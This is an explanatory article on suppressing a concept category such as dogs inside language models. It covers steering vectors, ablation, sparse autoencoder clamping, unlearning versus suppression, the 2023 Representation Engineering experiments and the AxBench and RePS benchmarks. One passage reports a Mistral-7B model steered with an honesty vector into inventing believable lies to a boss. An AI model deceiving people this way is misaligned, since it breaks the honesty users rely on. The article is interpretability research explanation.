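# Suppressing a whole category, such as dogs, inside an AI model

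## How a model represents a category and how it can be changed

Category suppression reduces how much a whole category, such as dogs, influences an AI model's output. Researchers do this by altering either the numbers the model computes while it runs or its weights, the stored numbers set during training. Some want to check that they have correctly located a concept inside the model. Others hope to remove dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, from a trained model. Dogs are a harmless test case, and an early demonstration in 2023 increased and decreased how much a language model talked about them.

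### Layers, activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, the transformer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. In "The dog slept because it was tired", the vector at "it" initially has nothing to do with animals, but attention can add information from "dog".

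The vector at a given layer and word position is called an activation. Each layer adds to the running vector, and what it adds remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A change at a single layer can therefore alter the output many layers later.

Most work on suppression rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write it as a weighted sum:

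a = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + residual

Here a is the activation, each h is the direction of one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept at that point in the text. Most of the strengths are zero. At the word "poodle", the strength might be high for "dog", lower for "pet" and "curly hair", and zero for "Tuesday". If d is the dog direction, scaled to length 1, then the dot product a·d (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) gives a "dog reading" for the activation.

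To find d, a researcher can run the model on text about dogs and on comparable text about other things, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies seven papers that compared ways of computing a direction from two such sets. This method, called the difference of means, did best in six of them.

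The linear representation hypothesis does not hold everywhere. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can treat any nonlinear feature as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and test data for each claim.

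How well a linear readout works can depend on how the feature is defined. In a model that had learned the board game Othello, linear readouts of black against white pieces reached 62–75% accuracy, while readouts of "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99%. A "dog direction" similarly depends on the text used to compute it, and one computed from pet-care articles might detect police dogs poorly.

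A model may also represent a category with more than one direction. Anthropic researchers argue in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a feature can span several dimensions and still behave linearly. If the model represents dogs this way, removing one direction leaves the rest of the representation in place.

### Fact targets and category targets

A fact target is an intervention aimed at one statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Laika flew aboard Sputnik 2". *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", describes knowledge editing as overwriting an answer within a specified scope while preserving behaviour outside it. The scope is fairly easy to define for a single fact. For example, RAVEL, a benchmark that Zhu and colleagues use, tests whether an intervention can make a model place Paris in Japan while the model still gives the city's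 language as French.

A category target is an intervention aimed at everything a model does with a kind of thing. For dogs that includes at least:

- the word, in its various forms and languages ("dog", "puppies", "Hund")
- the members, from poodles and beagles to Laika herself
- the properties, such as barking, fur and a keen nose
- the place under "animal", so that whatever holds of all animals holds of dogs
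- the use of all this in inference: Rex is a poodle, so Rex has lungs and should not eat chocolate.

There is some reason to expect a model to represent parts of this bundle together. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found features in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same concept across languages, in both text and pictures, and in both abstract discussion and concrete instances. A feature like this for dogs would respond to the German word "Hund" and to a photograph of a beagle.

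The properties and the inferences are less certain to follow. According to Lee and colleagues, a linear map could approximate the step from a country to its capital but not the step from a company to its chief executive, although the models had learned both relations well. Such maps turned up for pairs that often occur together in training text. Text mentions that dogs bark more often than it mentions the ancestry of a rare breed, so a model might well store the two facts differently. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses linear maps to model the step from a concept to its parent, such as from "dog" to "animal".

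The boundary of a category is hard to draw. Someone suppressing dogs has to decide whether the change should also affect wolves, hot dogs and the sentence "he dogged her footsteps", whereas someone editing a single fact, such as which spacecraft carried Laika, knows which answers should stay the same. A concept close in meaning to the target, such as wolf or cat, is called a neighbour, and any loss of ability outside the target is called collateral damage.

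### Changing activations and changing weights

Researchers commonly change activations in three ways. The simplest uses a steering vector, which they add to or subtract from the activation while the model runs. To push a model away from dogs, they subtract a fixed amount k of the dog direction:

a′ = a − k d

The same amount comes off every activation, whether or not it had any dog in it. Ablation instead measures how much dog is present and removes exactly that:

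a′ = a − (a·d) d

The dog reading of the new activation is zero whatever it was before.

Clamping relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. Its purpose is to undo superposition, the packing of more concepts into an activation than it has coordinates, by means of directions that are almost but not quite perpendicular. In the version that Templeton and colleagues trained, an encoder computes the strength of each feature i, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

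fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·a + bᵢ)

a ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

The training penalises both poor reconstruction and large total feature strength, so that few features fire on any one token. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. To clamp the dog feature, a researcher overrides its strength with a constant c. If everything else in the activation stays as it was, the result is

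a′ = a + (c − f_dog) v_dog

Setting c to zero turns the feature off, a negative value pushes the activation away from dogs, and a large positive value makes dogs appear in unrelated outputs.

These interventions last only while someone applies them. *SALVE* (2025) attaches a small piece of code to one layer of an image classifier. The code suppresses classes by adding a vector built from autoencoder features at that layer, and removing it restores the original model.

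A change to the weights stays. One version, which Wehner and colleagues call weight orthogonalisation, edits a matrix W that writes into the running vector:

W′ = W − d dᵀ W

After this edit, the matrix can no longer write anything along d, on any input. Researchers make the edit once, whereas they must repeat ablation on every run. Changing activations can also amount to changing weights, since adding a steering vector at a feed-forward layer is equivalent to changing that layer's bias, which is one of the weights. Other methods retrain the weights, for instance until the model's activations on the unwanted material resemble random noise.

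Erasure is a lasting change to the weights that aims to remove knowledge of a concept. A lasting change is not necessarily thorough. For example, an orthogonalised model can no longer write along one direction, but it may still hold a great deal of information about dogs elsewhere.

### A worked example with cats

Suppose activations had only three coordinates. Let the dog direction be d = (1, 0, 0) and the cat direction be (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.8, a large overlap. Researchers call this overlap between the representations of two concepts entanglement.

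The activation (4, 3, 0) is five times the cat direction, so its cat reading is 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5. Its dog reading is 4, although the text mentions no dog. Ablating the dog direction sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 3, 0), whose cat reading is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The ablation was meant to remove only dogs, but it also removed nearly two thirds of the cat signal.

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) show in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that ablating one direction leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of another's squared length, where ρ is the dot product of the two directions. Here that fraction is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, which matches the fall in squared length from 25 to 9. Cats would have lost only 1% of their squared length with an overlap of 0.1, and all of it if the directions had been exactly opposite (ρ = −1).

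A linear map can remove dogs and keep cats intact, but it must amplify something else. For example, a slanted projection can send the dog vector (1, 0, 0) to zero and leave the cat vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) unchanged, but it also sends (0, 1, 0) to (1.33, 1, 0), stretching it by a factor of 1.67. Samanta and colleagues prove that any linear map that removes one vector and preserves the other has a worst-case stretch of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the overlap between the two. This minimum is 1.67 for the overlap of 0.8 here, and rises to about 7 at an overlap of 0.99.

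The three ways of changing an activation also affect other categories, such as cats, differently. The autoencoder in the table is an ideal one, with a dog feature that responds to dogs but not to cats.

| Operation | Dog activation (5, 0, 0) | Cat activation (4, 3, 0) | Teapot activation (0, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 4d | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (−4, 0, 2) |
| Ablate d | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
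| Clamp the dog feature to 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

Subtracting a fixed amount of the dog direction leaves some of it in activations that strongly represent dogs, and gives the teapot's activation a dog reading of −4. Ablating the direction leaves the teapot's activation unchanged but damages the cat's, which partly overlaps with the dog direction. Clamping the dog feature looks best, because the weights that detect a feature need not match the direction the feature writes, so an encoder can learn not to respond to the part of a cat's activation that merely resembles a dog's.

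Real autoencoders are imperfect. The ones that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the features. Zhu and colleagues also describe a fault called feature absorption, in which training can merge two concepts into a single feature when one always implies the other. Every poodle is a dog, so a "dog" feature may not cover exactly what its label suggests. Researchers may also find no dog feature at all, because autoencoders are trained without a list of concepts to find.

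*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) gives the arithmetic some support with a small image experiment, using a network that reconstructs colours and has red tied to a known direction. Projecting out red raised the reconstruction error for red from 0.000 to 0.284. Across the other colours, the error tracked the square of their similarity to red almost perfectly, much as the ρ² rule predicts. When the experimenters ablated weights instead, the error also rose for cyan, red's opposite on the colour wheel. However, they had arranged the network's geometry in advance, and nobody has done that for dogs in a commercial language model.

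### Four kinds of evidence

Finding a direction that separates dog text from other text does not show that the model uses that direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible experiments into four kinds, each supporting a different conclusion.

Correlation experiments test whether the reading along a direction predicts the presence of the concept, ideally on kinds of text not used to find the direction. Manipulation experiments strengthen or weaken the activity and compare the output with an untouched baseline; a difference is evidence that the activity has a causal effect. Termination experiments remove the activity and measure what the model can no longer do, to test whether the activity was necessary. Recovery experiments remove the concept completely, restore only the identified activity, and check whether the ability returns, which would show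 that the activity was sufficient.

For dogs, a correlation experiment would check that the reading along the dog direction is high on sentences about beagles and low on sentences about teapots. A manipulation experiment would subtract that direction and count mentions of dogs in the model's output. A termination experiment would ablate the direction and ask the model whether a poodle named Rex has lungs.

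Different tests of whether a direction represents a concept can disagree. Zou and colleagues used several statistical methods on the same material to compute directions for utility, roughly how pleasant a described situation is, in the language model LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. The direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, predicted utility most accurately but had almost no effect on the model's writing when they strengthened or suppressed it. Another direction, taken from the difference between two prompts, predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The difference between class means did best overall on prediction, steering and removal.

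If pushing a model along a direction makes it write less about dogs, but removing that direction takes nothing away from the model, then the direction can control the output, but the model relies at least partly on something else to answer questions. A correlation between a direction and dogs is even weaker evidence that the model uses that direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that research between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information present in activations, and they caution that drawing conclusions from this presence requires care.

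### Silence, worse reasoning and lost knowledge

A successful intervention on dogs can leave a model in any of three conditions, and a single measurement rarely tells them apart.

Counting dog words in the output, or checking the probability of the word "dog", is enough to show that a model no longer mentions dogs. Suppression means reducing a concept's influence on output, so it requires nothing more than this. The model may still describe "a loyal animal that barks" or correctly answer indirect questions about dogs. The return of a suppressed concept under indirect questioning is called leakage.

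**The model reasons worse with the concept.** Test questions for this effect should depend on knowledge of dogs without requiring the word in the answer, such as whether Rex the poodle is a mammal or which of four animals would help a blind person cross a road. A model can pass or fail these questions whether or not it still prints "dog". The evaluation also needs scores on neighbouring categories and unrelated subjects, because an intervention that damages the model in general will lower its score on dogs too.

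**The knowledge is gone.** This claim is by far the hardest to define, and even harder to prove. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define "untraining" as removing the influence of particular training examples. Untraining a thousand pages about dogs would leave what the model learned about dogs from other pages. "Unlearning" a concept should instead produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without any example of it. They concede that listing every such example may be impossible in practice, and this seems almost certain for dogs, which appear in novels, idioms and veterinary manuals. A model could meet this standard and still have some knowledge of dogs, because, as *Position* notes, a retrained model may still give some probability to the removed answers if the remaining data support them. For example, a model trained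 only on text about wolves could guess a fair amount about dogs.

Researchers who look inside a model after an attempt to remove a concept often find it still there. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to try to restore concepts that unlearning methods had supposedly deleted. Most of the methods had only suppressed the concepts, which could still be recovered from intermediate layers even though output tests indicated success. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation. The last stage of a model, which turns activations into words, can become insensitive to a concept that earlier layers still encode. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an intermediate grade between suppressing a concept in the output and truly forgetting it, in which the internal representation is weaker but not gone.

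Samanta and colleagues used networks small enough to trace, so they could directly observe the difference between losing a feature and no longer reporting it. Each network compressed 16 input features into 4 numbers and then reconstructed them. The researchers trained the networks to stop reporting one feature, then measured how well the output for that feature ranked inputs that had it above inputs that lacked it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In networks where the target feature shared an axis with another feature, the score after suppression was 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias on that output, raised the score to 0.815, so those networks still represented the feature.

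When training could also alter the layer that forms the internal representation, restoring the bias no longer had any effect (0.501), and the score of a simple linear readout of the internal state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. By these two tests the feature was gone, but more flexible readouts could still detect traces of it.

A claim that a language model has lost its knowledge of dogs may likewise be wrong, because a better readout might still find that knowledge. Relearning, which is brief further training on related text, might also show that the claim is wrong by bringing the knowledge back.

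## The 2023 dogs demonstration and the Eiffel Tower edit

The early demonstration with dogs comes from *Representation Engineering*, the paper in which Zou and colleagues set out the four kinds of evidence. One short section describes two experiments on LLaMA-2-Chat-13B, a Meta chat model with 13 billion weights. The first changes a fact, so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The second makes the model write more or less about dogs. The researchers used the same method to find a direction in both cases, so changing a fact can be compared fairly directly with turning a category up or down.

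### How to make a reading vector

Zou and colleagues call their method linear artificial tomography, by analogy with brain scans. It produces a reading vector, which is a direction at one layer of the model. The version that fits the dogs experiment has five steps:

1. Take an ordinary instruction and an answer to it. Write the instruction in two versions, an experimental one that should bring out the target and a reference one that should not.
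2. Run the model on each version followed by the same answer, stopping after the first token of the answer, then after the second, and so on. Each time, record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract each reference activation from the matching experimental one, and scale the difference to length 1 so that a few large differences cannot dominate.
4. Compute the first principal component of these differences, which is the line along which they vary most.
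5. Decide which end of that line means "more of the target".

Suppose the instruction asks for tips on staying healthy, and the answer begins "Eat plenty of vegetables". The model processes those words twice, once with a sentence about dogs in the prompt and once without. The answer is the same both times, so any difference in the activation at "vegetables" must come from that sentence. However, much of the difference is specific to vegetables. Across many pairs, these specific parts point in different directions, so the part the pairs share stands out. The researchers generally use between 5 and 128 pairs.

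The fourth step needs some care, because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average from the data. Here the average difference is exactly what the researcher is looking for. Take four differences, (0.98, 0.2) twice and then (0.98, −0.2) twice, where the first coordinate stands for dogs. Their average is (0.98, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.2) and (0, −0.2), so the first principal component would be the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with dogs. The formula in the paper avoids this by reversing every other difference:

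Dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ (A⁺ᵢ − A⁻ᵢ)

Here A⁺ᵢ and A⁻ᵢ are the experimental and reference activations of pair i. Half of the differences now point towards dogs and half point away, their average is zero, and the first principal component is the dog coordinate. In this simple example, the difference of means would give the same direction. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the researchers need the fifth step, where they choose the sign using the examples' known labels.

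The result depends on the examples. Zou and colleagues found that a small fraction of runs with few examples went badly because the first component captured a superficial feature of the sample.

The researchers steered the model with the reading vector, scaled by a coefficient. Because this pushes every activation the same way, they also tried contrast vectors, which are computed for each new input by running the model on it under two opposite prompts and taking the difference. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LLaMA-2-Chat-13B scored 35.9% without steering, 42.4% with reading vectors for honesty and 54.0% with contrast vectors. The dogs and Eiffel Tower experiments both used reading vectors, which scored lower on this test.

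### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

For the Eiffel Tower edit, Zou and colleagues had the model write sentences about the tower being in Paris, then copied each sentence with "Rome" in place of "Paris". In the accompanying prompt, they asked for a statement about the fact that the tower is in "Paris, France" or in "Rome, Italy". The answers themselves differed by a word, unlike in the vegetable example. The researchers computed a reading vector from these pairs and added it while the model ran.

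The researchers illustrate the result with two sample exchanges. In the first, with the vector added, the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In the second, which brings in the Louvre, the model infers that the tower and the museum are in different locations and correctly leaves the Louvre in Paris. The researchers conclude that the edit holds under a different form of question and is specific to the tower.

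The Louvre is a good test of whether the vector simply means "Rome rather than Paris", which it might, because the paired sentences differ only in the city. If it did, adding it to every activation should move the Louvre as well, and the two landmarks would again share a city. The model's answer counts against this interpretation.

It is still only one landmark in one exchange. Notre-Dame might have moved, or the Louvre might have at a higher coefficient. The two exchanges also don't establish how much the edit changed other beliefs about the tower, such as whether it stands near the Seine or the Tiber. The researchers give no success rate over many questions. The edit is also temporary, unlike edits that write a new fact into the weights.

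### Turning talk of dogs up and down

For dogs, Zou and colleagues took the instructions and answers from Alpaca, a general dataset for training models to follow instructions. The experimental prompt was an Alpaca instruction followed by "Think about dogs when you answer the question." The reference prompt was the same instruction without that sentence. They used the resulting vectors to activate and suppress the concept while the model wrote. In the caption to their sample outputs, they report raising or suppressing the model's "tendency to generate text related to the concept of dogs".

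The form of the prompt affects what the vector can represent. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use one kind of prompt for concepts and another for functions, or things a model does, such as lying. For a concept like risk, they show the model a passage and ask how much risk it contains, to draw out what the model knows. For a function like honesty, they instruct the model to behave in a certain way and record its activations as it answers.

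The paper treats dogs as a "non-numerical" concept because it makes little sense to ask for the amount of dogs in a passage. The prompt instead follows the pattern for functions, so the vector reflects what changes in the model when it is told to think about dogs. This may differ from the activity the model uses to work out that a poodle is a mammal.

Later experiments on other models suggest that such an instruction does have an effect inside the model while it processes an answer about vegetables. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* describes a test in which one of Google's models repeated an unrelated sentence. The model represented a concept more strongly when instructed to think about it than when instructed not to. In *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs*, the effect appeared in every model evaluated, across three model families and at sizes down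 to 270 million parameters (weights). The gap between "think" and "don't think" generally emerged in the second half of the layers. An instruction to think about dogs therefore probably has an internal effect that the method can find, even in answers that never mention dogs.

The vector may also partly represent having an additional request to follow, or a general readiness to write about animals, because the experimental prompt has an extra sentence. vgel.me's *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, which reimplements the method with public code, gives an example of this problem. Its author wanted a vector for being high on psychedelic drugs and needed an opposite. The word "sober" alone would have mixed alcohol into the vector, so the author wrote "sober from psychedelic drugs".

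A reference prompt for dogs could similarly be "Think about teapots when you answer the question". This would cancel out the effect of the extra sentence, but subtracting the vector would push the model towards teapots. Using many different objects in the reference prompts would make the push towards any one of them weak.

### What the sample outputs support

The dogs result comes from a small manipulation experiment and gives some evidence that the vector causally affects whether the model writes about dogs. The researchers mostly claim no more than this. They present dogs as an example in a chapter on "frontiers" of their approach, and the caption refers only to a tendency to generate text. The section title, "Knowledge and Model Editing", could suggest an effect on the model's knowledge, which the dogs experiment doesn't measure.

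Text generated with dogs suppressed is particularly hard to interpret, because most text does not mention dogs anyway. The absence of dogs is informative only if the unmodified model would usually have mentioned them in response to the same prompt. Measuring this requires counting mentions across many prompts, and Zou and colleagues ran tests on that scale for other targets. To test their directions for utility, they cut 250 short scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted. They then compared the two continuations using a separate model that scores how positive a text is. A similar test for dogs could use 250 unfinished stories set in parks and farmyards and count how many of the continuations mention a dog.

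They also asked LLaMA-2-Chat-13B to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and 60% of its descriptions were of a black woman. Subtracting a vector for bias reduced this to 13%. No such figures exist for the dogs vector, but other researchers later measured suppression on 500 concepts.

The experiment that follows dogs in the paper has two further checks that would have helped. Its target was the tendency to recite famous quotations word for word, which LLaMA-2-13B did 89.3% of the time on a set of more than 100. The researchers took a direction for memorised quotations and tried it in three forms:

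| Change to the activations | Quotations completed exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 89.3% |
| Add the vector with its coordinates shuffled | 85.4% |
| Add the vector | 81.6% |
| Subtract the vector | 47.6% |

The shuffled vector is important because almost any large disturbance might make a model recite less accurately. It lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while subtracting the real vector lowered it by almost 42, so most of the fall came from the direction itself. The dogs experiment has no comparison with a shuffled vector.

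Subtracting a memorisation direction made the model recite much less, but its accuracy in giving the years of well-known historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%. The dogs vector might work in the same way and reduce writing about dogs without affecting the model's knowledge of them. The sample outputs are consistent with both this and a real loss of knowledge, because nobody asked the suppressed model a question that required knowledge of dogs.

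Zou and colleagues also did not test the effect on neighbouring concepts, such as cats and wolves, or on unrelated subjects. In another experiment, they added a fixed vector for harmfulness to the model Vicuna-13B to make it refuse dangerous requests. The share of harmless requests it followed, with no attempt to trick it, fell from 94% to 86%. Harmfulness is a very different target from dogs, but the result is a good reason to expect some unintended damage from the same operation.

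The section on dogs does not state which layers the researchers changed or what coefficient they used to set the strength of the change. vgel.me shows how much the coefficient can matter. The author asked Mistral-7B, a smaller model, what to tell the boss after arriving late because of a party. With an honesty vector subtracted at strength 2, the model offered the excuse that the sky was green. At strength 1.5, it produced a believable lie, that the party had been a work event. Adding the vector for psychedelic drugs made one answer collapse into repeated characters. A model in that state would not mention dogs, but it would not write about anything else either, so a test of suppression should also check that the text still makes sense.

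Zou and colleagues did not run removal or recovery experiments on the dogs vector. It could easily be like their utility direction that steered the model well but made no noticeable difference when removed, so the result does not show whether the model needs the dogs vector to recognise a dog or reason about one.

### The two targets side by side

| | Eiffel Tower | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the vector | Sentences about one fact, with the city exchanged | General answers, with and without an instruction to think about dogs |
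| Intended change | Replace one answer with another | Write more or less about a topic |
| Directions of change shown | Towards Rome only | Towards and away from dogs |
| Sign of success | The tower is in Rome | Dogs appear more or less often than they otherwise would |
| Related item tested | The Louvre | None |
| Success rate | None | None |

The Eiffel Tower edit has to produce a specific new answer, so it fails if the model says that the tower is in Madrid, even though the model no longer says Paris. Suppressing dogs only requires the model to stop writing about them, so a story about a cat, a story about nothing in particular and a refusal to write would all count as success. This makes suppression easier to achieve, and a success reveals less about what has changed inside the model.

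The researchers meant the dogs vector to influence whatever the model was writing, and they derived it from answers on many subjects. The Eiffel Tower vector comes from sentences about a single building. A few questions about other landmarks would largely check its limits, but a proper test of the dogs vector would need to cover breeds, idioms, veterinary questions and other animals.

The evidence for the fact edit is also somewhat better, though there is just as little of it. The question about the Louvre required the model to make an inference from the new location, and it did so correctly. An equivalent test for dogs would subtract the vector, then ask whether Rex the poodle has lungs and whether a cat does. If the model answered both correctly while its stories contained no dogs, the subtraction would have changed what it writes about but left it able to use at least that piece of knowledge.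 If it failed only on the poodle, that would be a first sign that suppression had affected its reasoning about dogs.

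## Suppressing 500 concepts and comparing with instructions

The dogs demonstration included sample outputs but no success rate. In 2025 a group at Stanford University tested similar interventions on hundreds of concepts and compared them with the much simpler method of telling the model in words what to include or avoid. Instructions suppressed concepts better than steering vectors did in all six of the group's main comparisons.

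### What AxBench contains

In January 2025 the group released *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts in a model's activations and for making the model write about them. The concepts come from lists of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. The group sampled 500 feature descriptions for each of four layers, two in the 2-billion-weight model and two in the 9-billion-weight model, and named the dataset Concept500. The descriptions include "terms related to online gambling and casinos" and "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects". Many are narrower than a category like dogs, because these automatic labels tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas.

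For each concept, OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses to ordinary instructions, working the concept into each one. For example, when asked what a fixed asset is in finance, it compared one to a protein structure. The training data also contain 72 responses without the concept, and these are the same for every concept.

To test steering, the researchers changed the model's activations at 14 strengths while it answered ten new instructions per concept. Another language model rated the responses, and the ratings gave an overall score from 0 to 2. The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to compute the score.

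| Method | Detecting the concept (0.5 is guessing) | Adding the concept (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.712 | 0.127 |

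The last three methods may have done no better than unsteered models. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), three unsteered models scored between 0.159 and 0.169 on 50 AxBench concepts.

The dogs vector comes from linear artificial tomography. The AxBench version of that method paired activations at random, so in about half of the pairs both examples contained the concept or neither did. The dogs experiment used matched prompts that differed by one sentence, so the method's low score on AxBench is only weak evidence against that experiment.

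The two autoencoder rows show that choosing features with labelled examples made the autoencoder much better at detecting the concept but did not improve its steering score. Zou and colleagues had found the same split between detecting and steering with one of their utility directions.

### How RePS trains a vector to add and remove a concept

AxBench tested only adding concepts. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, May 2025) also tested suppressing them and introduced a new way of training the vectors, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS).

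RePS needs two responses to the same instruction x: an ordinary one, y, and one that contains the concept, yᶜ. Training adjusts a vector w so that two things happen. With w added to the activations, the model should prefer yᶜ, and with w removed from them, it should prefer y. Two quantities measure these preferences:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, w added) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, w added)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p(y | x, w removed) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, w removed)

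Here p is the probability that the model gives to a response, and |y| is the number of tokens in it. Dividing by the length stops long responses from losing merely because they contain more words. Training then minimises the sum

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sum shrinks as both preferences grow.

The weight β⁺ is the gap between log p(y | x) and log p(yᶜ | x) in the unmodified model, with a minimum of 1. An answer about finance that keeps mentioning proteins is very improbable, so the gap is usually large and training puts more weight on making that answer likely. The weight β⁻ uses the same gap with the sign reversed, so it is usually 1.

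An earlier method, BiPO, measured each probability relative to the unmodified model, which tends to keep the steered model close to its original behaviour. Wu, Yu and colleagues dropped this comparison in their method, RePS, because they wanted responses the original model would almost never write. When they used single vectors to add concepts to the Gemma 2 models, BiPO scored between 0.17 and 0.22, and RePS scored between 0.61 and 0.89.

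To remove w during training, they used a nulling formula:

h′ = h − (max(0, h·w) / ‖w‖²) w

Here h is the activation and ‖w‖ is the length of w. If w = (2, 0, 0) and h = (5, 1, 0), the dot product is 10. Dividing by ‖w‖² = 4 gives 2.5, and subtracting 2.5w from h leaves (0, 1, 0). Ablation gives the same result here, but the two operations differ when the activation points away from the concept. For h = (−5, 1, 0), the dot product is negative, so nulling changes nothing, whereas ablation would still set the first coordinate to zero.

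When the researchers tested suppression, they added the vector with a negative coefficient instead of using nulling. This is the same fixed subtraction that also altered the teapot's activation in the earlier example. The published suppression scores therefore measure an operation that was not used in training these vectors. Nulling might have done less damage to unrelated text.

### How the researchers scored suppression

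A test of suppression needs prompts that would normally lead the model to mention the concept. The researchers had a language model rewrite each test instruction so that it also asked for the concept. For dogs, a request for tips on wrapping a present might become a request for tips that mention dogs throughout. This solves a problem with the 2023 sample outputs, where the model might not have mentioned dogs even without suppression.

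A language model then gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2. One was for how fully the concept was absent, which is 2 minus the AxBench rating for its presence. The others were for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

S = 3 / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + 1/s₃)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, compared with 1.33 for an ordinary average. If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so a method cannot score well by producing gibberish that doesn't mention dogs.

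The combined score obscures some important differences. For example, a slightly awkward response scores 1.2 if it never mentions dogs but is only partly relevant, or if it is perfectly relevant but mentions dogs once or twice.

Errors by the judging model could also inflate suppression scores. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports several AxBench responses that the judge scored 0 for the concept even though the text was close to the topic or fully matched it. In a suppression test, the same mistake would produce a perfect score of 2 for absence.

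### Instructions against vectors

For the comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to avoid the concept, and the researchers placed it before the user's request. They also tested vectors from ordinary training, which are trained only to make responses containing the concept more likely, not to remove it.

| Model and layer | Instruction | Vector, ordinary training | Vector, RePS |
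|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Instructions scored 1.26 to 1.45 and RePS vectors 0.83 to 1.21. The gap was smallest at layer 10 of the smallest model (0.19) and largest at layer 31 of the 9B model (0.60). When users try to override the instruction, RePS vectors mostly do better than instructions, although the researchers showed this on a separate set of 20 rules that mainly concern format, such as writing only in capitals.

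Training vectors to remove concepts made little difference on Gemma 2, where ordinary training did slightly better. On the Gemma 3 models, RePS scored higher by 0.12 and 0.09. The differences may be small partly because the two kinds of training produced vectors pointing in similar directions.

Each Gemma 2 layer was tested on its own list of 500 concepts, so differences between the lists may explain part of why suppression scores better at earlier layers in the table. Model sizes are also hard to compare, because the Gemma 3 models were tested on only 100 concepts and could write up to 768 tokens, against 128 for Gemma 2. The table has no row for an unmodified model or for a random vector of the same length, which would show how much of each score comes from the particular direction.

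Instructing the model not to mention dogs scored highest, though the model must still recognise dogs to avoid mentioning them. A model can therefore avoid mentioning a concept without losing knowledge of it. Nobody asked the suppressed models questions that depended on the concept, so the vectors could have left knowledge and reasoning intact or damaged both.

One published sample shows that suppression can be partial. A user, writing in capitals, asked the 12B model for instructions on wrapping a present, also in capitals. With a vector for capital letters subtracted, the model introduced its answer as a guide "using all capital letters", so it had evidently registered the request, but it wrote the guide in ordinary type.

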